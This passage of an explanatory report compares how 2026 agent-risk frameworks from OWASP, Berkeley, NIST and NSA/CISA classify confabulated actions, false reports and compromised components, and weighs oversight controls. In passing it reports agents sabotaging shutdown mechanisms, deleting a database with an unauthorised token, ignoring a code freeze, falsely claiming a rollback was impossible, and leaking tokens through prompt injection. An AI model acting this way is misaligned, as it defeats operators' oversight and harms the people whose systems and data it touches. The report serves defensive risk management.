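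In the table below, a control counts as addressing both risks if it can limit harm from both a confabulated action and a bad component. The last column covers any step in which one model judges or describes another's work.

| Control | Invented or wrong argument | False report | Altered or hostile component | Invented name that an attacker registered | Serves both risks? | Can a model share the error? |
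|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking tools and arguments in code | Stops most inventions, misses a wrong but real order | No | No | Only with an approved list | Only with an approved list | No |
| Searching before fetching | No | No | No | Usually | Only for names | Yes, if it picks the wrong result |
| Approval by a person | Sometimes | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes | Yes, if the agent writes the summary |
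| Approval by a second model | Sometimes | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| Narrow permissions and sandboxes | Limits the loss | No | Limits the loss | Limits the loss | Yes | Only if a model writes the permissions |
| Reading the record back | Yes, after the event | Yes | Yes, through a separate connection | No | Yes | Only if a model compares them |
| Comparing the report with the log | No | Yes | No | No | No | Only if a model compares them |
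| Backups and delays | Repairs some damage | No | Repairs some damage | Repairs some damage | Yes | No |
| Inventories | No | No | Helps afterwards | Helps afterwards | No | Only if a model compiles them |
| Pinned versions and signatures | No | No | Stops later changes to files | No | No | No |
| Scanning | No | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | Only for names | Yes |
| Registry naming rules | No | No | No | Sometimes | Only for names | No |

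## 2026: how risk frameworks were revised for agents

Once the shop has chosen its controls, it still has to record its risks, perhaps in a supplier contract, an incident report or an insurer's form. The headings often come from a published framework. If the framework has no heading for a refund based on an invented order number, the shop may log the case as a customer complaint, and the people responsible for the agent may never hear of it. A framework for agents should therefore have an obvious place for confabulated actions, false reports and compromised run-time components, but few current frameworks have a place for all three.

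### OWASP's two lists

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, maintains a list of ten risks for applications built on language models and another for agentic applications. The 2025 edition of the first list has an entry called "excessive agency" for damage that happens because a model has more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires. The entry applies whatever made the model go wrong, and OWASP gives hallucination as one possible trigger. The list covers false content itself under "misinformation" and third-party models, data and packages under "supply chain".

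When an agent invents an order number and then issues a refund for it, the invention is therefore classed as misinformation and the refund as excessive agency. Two labels are more useful than one here, because the second gives the shop a reason to check the payment key and its limits, which it can change more easily than the model.

OWASP published the agentic list in December 2025. Most of its entries describe attacks, such as hijacking an agent's goal or poisoning its memory, and none is specifically about confabulation. A mistaken refund fits best under "tool misuse", and if one agent passes the mistake to others it may become a "cascading failure". A false report fits no entry well, since the nearest, "human-agent trust exploitation", is mainly about using people's trust in an agent to manipulate them. The list covers run-time components much better, because its supply-chain entry includes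 tools and other parts that an agent loads while working.

### The Berkeley profile and a critic at Stanford

In February 2026 the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, published its Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile. The center is not the Berkeley group that redefined confabulation in *MIRAGE-Bench*. The 55-page profile extends NIST's 2023 framework to agents and keeps that framework's functions. The risks it lists include agents that subvert oversight, copy themselves or collude, and misinformation that cascades from one agent to another. This last risk would cover a complaints agent that passes a misread request to a payments agent, but it applies less naturally to an agent working alone that invents an order number.

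Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy*, published in March, criticized the profile most sharply. It calls the profile the most comprehensive public framework for agent risk and agrees with treating agents as untrusted, but argues that the profile's controls do not match the risks.

One of the critic's objections concerns human oversight. Under Map 3.5, the profile recommends checkpoints that start when an agent has run unsupervised for too long, made too many calls or asked for something outside its scope. The critic replies that agents do not work in separate steps with room for a checkpoint between them. An agent writing a report may search, fetch data and delegate the formatting in one run, so it has already made the important decisions when it reaches the threshold. The critic would instead require approval before any sensitive action.

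The emergency shutdowns in Govern 1.7 and Manage 2.4 are also inadequate. The profile cites tests in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism 79 times out of 100, but according to the critic, it does not explain how a shutdown would work on an agent that tries to get around it. Stopping one agent also doesn't stop any others to which it has delegated work or given keys. And the profile relies on permissions set in advance, although it acknowledges that an agent's scope can grow and shrink with its objectives.

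Agents with tools work in separate steps, which is the best reply to the first point. Except when tools run on the model supplier's own servers, the software that runs each tool call can count the calls, compare each one with the permitted scope, and pause. The critic's approval gate depends on the same pause, so it would be impossible if checkpoints were. The critic is right that counting calls can be too slow. At PocketOS, a single call deleted the database and its backups, so a limit on the number of calls would not have stopped it.

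Fixed permissions are also more useful than the critic allows. A payment key capped at 50 euros works because the agent cannot raise the cap, however its plans change. The critic's alternative, a filter that checks each action against a list of allowed ones, also requires someone to write the list in advance. The critic's point about delegated work is harder to answer. A shop that stops its complaints agent should also cancel every key the agent has passed on, which a single off switch will not do.

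The article promotes its author's own catalogue of 48 controls and gives no test results for them. An approval gate in particular depends on the approver's judgment, and most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

### What companies told NIST

NIST had opened its own inquiry in January 2026 with a request for information on agent security. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a digest of the replies published by the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, describes the request as focused on risks specific to machine learning rather than ordinary software defects. NIST named attacks such as prompt injection, poisoned data and backdoored models. It also asked about models that endanger a system without any tampering, because they game their instructions or pursue the wrong objective. An agent that guesses an order number while trying to help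 is doing neither, so confabulation was peripheral to the inquiry.

On February 17, before the replies came in, NIST launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry-led standards and open protocols for agents, and research into their security and identity. The initiative did not classify risks, so it left the 2024 categories unchanged.

More than 80 substantive replies arrived in March. The most common request, made by Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi and others, was for NIST to add material on agents to its current frameworks and its catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, rather than create a parallel set of rules. NIST already had a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, which applies its cybersecurity framework to AI, and was preparing "overlays" that adapt the SP 800-53 controls to AI systems.

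Many of the replies still described agents as fundamentally different from both chatbots and conventional software. Boston Consulting Group argued that, with agents, the main security concern is which actions the system may carry out, and no longer what content the model might produce. The 2024 profile had left out much the same issue.

Indirect prompt injection worried the respondents most. Perplexity, CrowdStrike, the Frontier Model Forum and Elastic all wanted at least one layer of enforcement outside the model that always applies the same rule, such as a refund cap. Two research organisations cited attacks that succeeded more than 90% of the time when adapted to the defences they faced. The respondents were arguing mainly about attackers, but a cap would also limit the loss from a confabulated refund.

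In a reply, researchers at Princeton argued that critical infrastructure needs reliability of 99.9% to 99.999%. To complete 50-step tasks with 99.9% reliability, an agent could make only about one mistake in 50,000 steps, assuming errors are independent.

### When an authorised agent causes harm

Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that the definition of an incident in the Federal Information Security Modernization Act does not fit an agent that causes harm while acting with authorisation. NIST repeats that definition in SP 800-61, its guide to responding to cybersecurity incidents.

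The definition covers two kinds of event. The first endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system "without lawful authority". The second violates, or imminently threatens to violate, the law, security policies or procedures, or rules on acceptable use. When the shop's agent refunds the wrong customer, it uses a valid key for a permitted purpose and the payment service works normally, so the refund is not clearly an incident of the first kind. It is an incident of the second kind only if it violated one of the shop's policies.

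The argument is weaker for the most serious cases. The PocketOS agent used a token nobody had given it for the task, and the Replit agent ignored a code freeze. An investigator could reasonably treat either as a policy violation under the existing wording. The definition fits worst when an agent stays within its permissions but gets something wrong, which is the kind of mistake a refund agent is most likely to make.

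NIST held a workshop on the subject on May 14 with more than 400 participants. The resulting report covers both attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November 2 bulletin announcing the report, lists an update of SP 800-61 among the main areas for future work. The agency also wants to clarify the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users.

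### From AI to SI

The "SI" in that title stands for super intelligence. The workshop took place more than four months before the term became official. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order to replace "artificial intelligence" with it across the executive branch, as The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, which set a deadline of November 28. Existing legal definitions stayed as they were for the time being, according to Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*

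The change is confusing because "superintelligence" typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) notes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Giella also notes that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December. NIST's usage is much more modest. In October it defined an SI agent system in almost the same words it had used for an AI agent system in January, and the shop's refund agent would meet that definition. Anyone searching for NIST's recent work on agents now has to try both terms.

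### Uninstructed actions

The October definition comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the agencies say they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

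They define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The policies can be explicit or implicit, but they must be intended to set the limits of the task or ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. The harm need not reach anyone outside the organisation.

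This provides much of what Anthropic and Microsoft had asked for. The agencies explain that a cybersecurity incident targets an information system, whereas a control incident originates in the AI system, so one event can be both. Their examples of non-cyber control incidents include unauthorised financial transactions and unauthorised communication with outside parties. Including implicit policies matters for the Claude models that attacked real companies during security exercises, because nobody had given those models an explicit list of permitted targets.

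A mistaken refund is harder to classify. The shop told its agent to issue refunds but didn't ask it to refund a stranger, and surely implied that it shouldn't. A single payment of 38.50 euros probably isn't "significant", though a whole night of such payments might be. The agencies leave a common severity scale to future work and ask each organisation to set its own criteria.

The Philadelphia tip is also awkward because Anthropic had told the model to invent tasks for web pages and carry them out, so in a sense it had instructed the model to submit something. Whether that included a false murder tip depends on how much an instruction implies.

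False reports are even harder to classify, because the definition is about actions. The Replit agent's claim that a rollback was impossible could qualify, since people can't oversee an agent that misinforms them about the state of their systems. Falsely telling a customer that a refund is on its way has much less to do with the operator's oversight.

The definition mostly excludes attacks made through a component. In a footnote, the agencies count anything an agent does because of a prompt injection or a deliberately backdoored model as instructed. The developer's assistant in the Supabase case, which posted secret tokens after reading instructions to do so in a support ticket, was therefore acting as instructed. This classification is odd from the developer's point of view, since the developer had asked only to see the latest ticket, but it is useful because an attack requires a different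 response from an error the agent made without an attacker.

The distinction is hard to apply when a coding agent invents a package name that an attacker has registered. Inventing the name is uninstructed. Once the package is installed, the agent can follow hostile instructions in it, and those actions are instructed. The footnote excludes instructed actions only as the "primary cause" of a control incident, so the investigator must decide which step was primary. An accidental fault in a component can fall outside both definitions. If an agent refunds the wrong amount because a supplier's price was wrong, it has followed its instructions and there has been no attack.

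Several of the practices address faults in Anthropic's exercises. Practice 1.3 is to give agents clear limits and rules of engagement, and practice 1.5 is to restrict network access, if possible to a list of approved destinations. Practice 1.8 is for organisations to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. For suppliers' components, the agencies mostly refer to existing supply-chain risk guidance.

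In the opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that NIST's playbook leaves victims "dangerously exposed". The October practices do include a channel for affected outsiders to report incidents (2.3) and a practice on coordinating with affected parties. But all of this is voluntary, so victims still depend on the goodwill of the company whose agent did the damage.

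### A draft on attacks and a new framework

On November 9 NIST released a draft of SP 2400-102, which continues an older series on attacks against machine learning. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), Maia Hamin of NIST and four co-authors from NIST, a university, a company and the UK AI Security Institute classify attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In its bulletin, NIST says the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems and mentions a new index of them. NIST is accepting comments until December 18.

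A taxonomy that classifies attacks by the attacker's goals and knowledge covers compromised tool servers and prompt injections. It excludes a confabulated refund unless an attacker provoked it. That limit is sensible for a document about attacks, but a company that used the taxonomy as its only list of agent risks would overlook the mistakes its agent makes without an attacker.

NIST is also revising its general framework. In an announcement dated December 9, 2026, it presents a draft SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 as the successor to the 2023 framework and asks for public comment. The illustration in the announcement still has the four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, but NIST could place confabulation under any of them, so keeping them settles little about agents.

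Some of the revision has nothing to do with agents. NIST notes that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the 2023 framework. Removing "misinformation" need not affect confabulation, which NIST treated as a separate risk in 2024. Removing the term from OWASP's list would be more disruptive, because the list uses it as the heading for false content.

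### Where each framework puts the three faults

Some of these placements follow from a framework's definitions or scope, not from a heading that names the fault.

| Framework | Confabulated action | False report | Compromised run-time component |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST generative AI profile (2024) | Confabulation, but with remedies meant for readers | Confabulation | Value chain, or information security if there is an attacker |
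| OWASP list for language-model applications (2025) | Misinformation for the invention, excessive agency for the action | Misinformation | Supply chain |
| OWASP list for agentic applications (December 2025) | Tool misuse, or cascading failures if it spreads | No clear place | Agentic supply chain |
| Berkeley profile (February 2026) | Cascading misinformation, if it spreads between agents | Subverting oversight, if it misleads a supervisor | Third-party risk, in the NIST framework it extends |
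| NIST, NSA and CISA practices (October 2026) | Control incident, if significant and outside the operator's limits | Control incident only if it undermines oversight | Cybersecurity incident, with the agent counted as instructed |
| NIST attack taxonomy, draft (November 2026) | Outside its scope unless an attacker causes it | Outside its scope unless an attacker causes it | Within its scope, as an attack |

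Compromised components are the best-established risk in the frameworks, probably because security specialists had been classifying supply-chain attacks long before agents existed. False reports by agents are the least established. Older documents treat them as false content, while newer ones focus on what agents do and give less attention to what agents tell people afterwards.

### Extending the old categories or adding new ones

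One argument for extending the 2024 categories is that their definitions already cover most of these faults, because a tool call is a form of output. Keeping the categories also means companies don't need a second set of records. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the US, has taken a similar approach. OCC (2026) gives bank examiners a framework with "extensions" to the existing rules on model risk and a section on third-party and vendor risk, although it also adds risk tiers for agents.

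Wallsten and Oh Lam expect a voluntary NIST standard to become a benchmark in negligence cases, government purchasing and insurance, so companies would in practice have to follow it. The cost of compliance is a heavier burden for small firms. ACT, an association of app developers, warned NIST against writing guidance as if every company had the resources of the largest cloud companies.

The argument for new categories is that an existing definition can cover a fault without leading companies to the right remedy. The "excessive agency" category would lead a company to cap the refunds its agent can issue, but the 2024 profile's entry on confabulation is unlikely to. The October definition also gives companies a reason to record harm caused by an authorised agent, which the older definition may not cover.

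But a new category can cover failures with different causes. "Tool misuse" could describe an agent that invented an order number, one that obeyed a hostile note or one that misunderstood the returns policy. The shop would fix the first by tracing the source of each tool argument, the second by limiting what outside text can trigger and the third by rewriting the agent's instructions. If its incident log recorded only "tool misuse", the shop would not know which fix to make first.

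The two approaches are compatible if a company records the cause and the action separately. The mistaken refund would then be recorded as an unauthorised payment caused by confabulation, and a refund made through an altered tool would be recorded as an unauthorised payment with a different cause. NIST could move in this direction by restoring the suggested action on cascading impacts that it dropped from its April 2024 draft, and tagging it with both risks.
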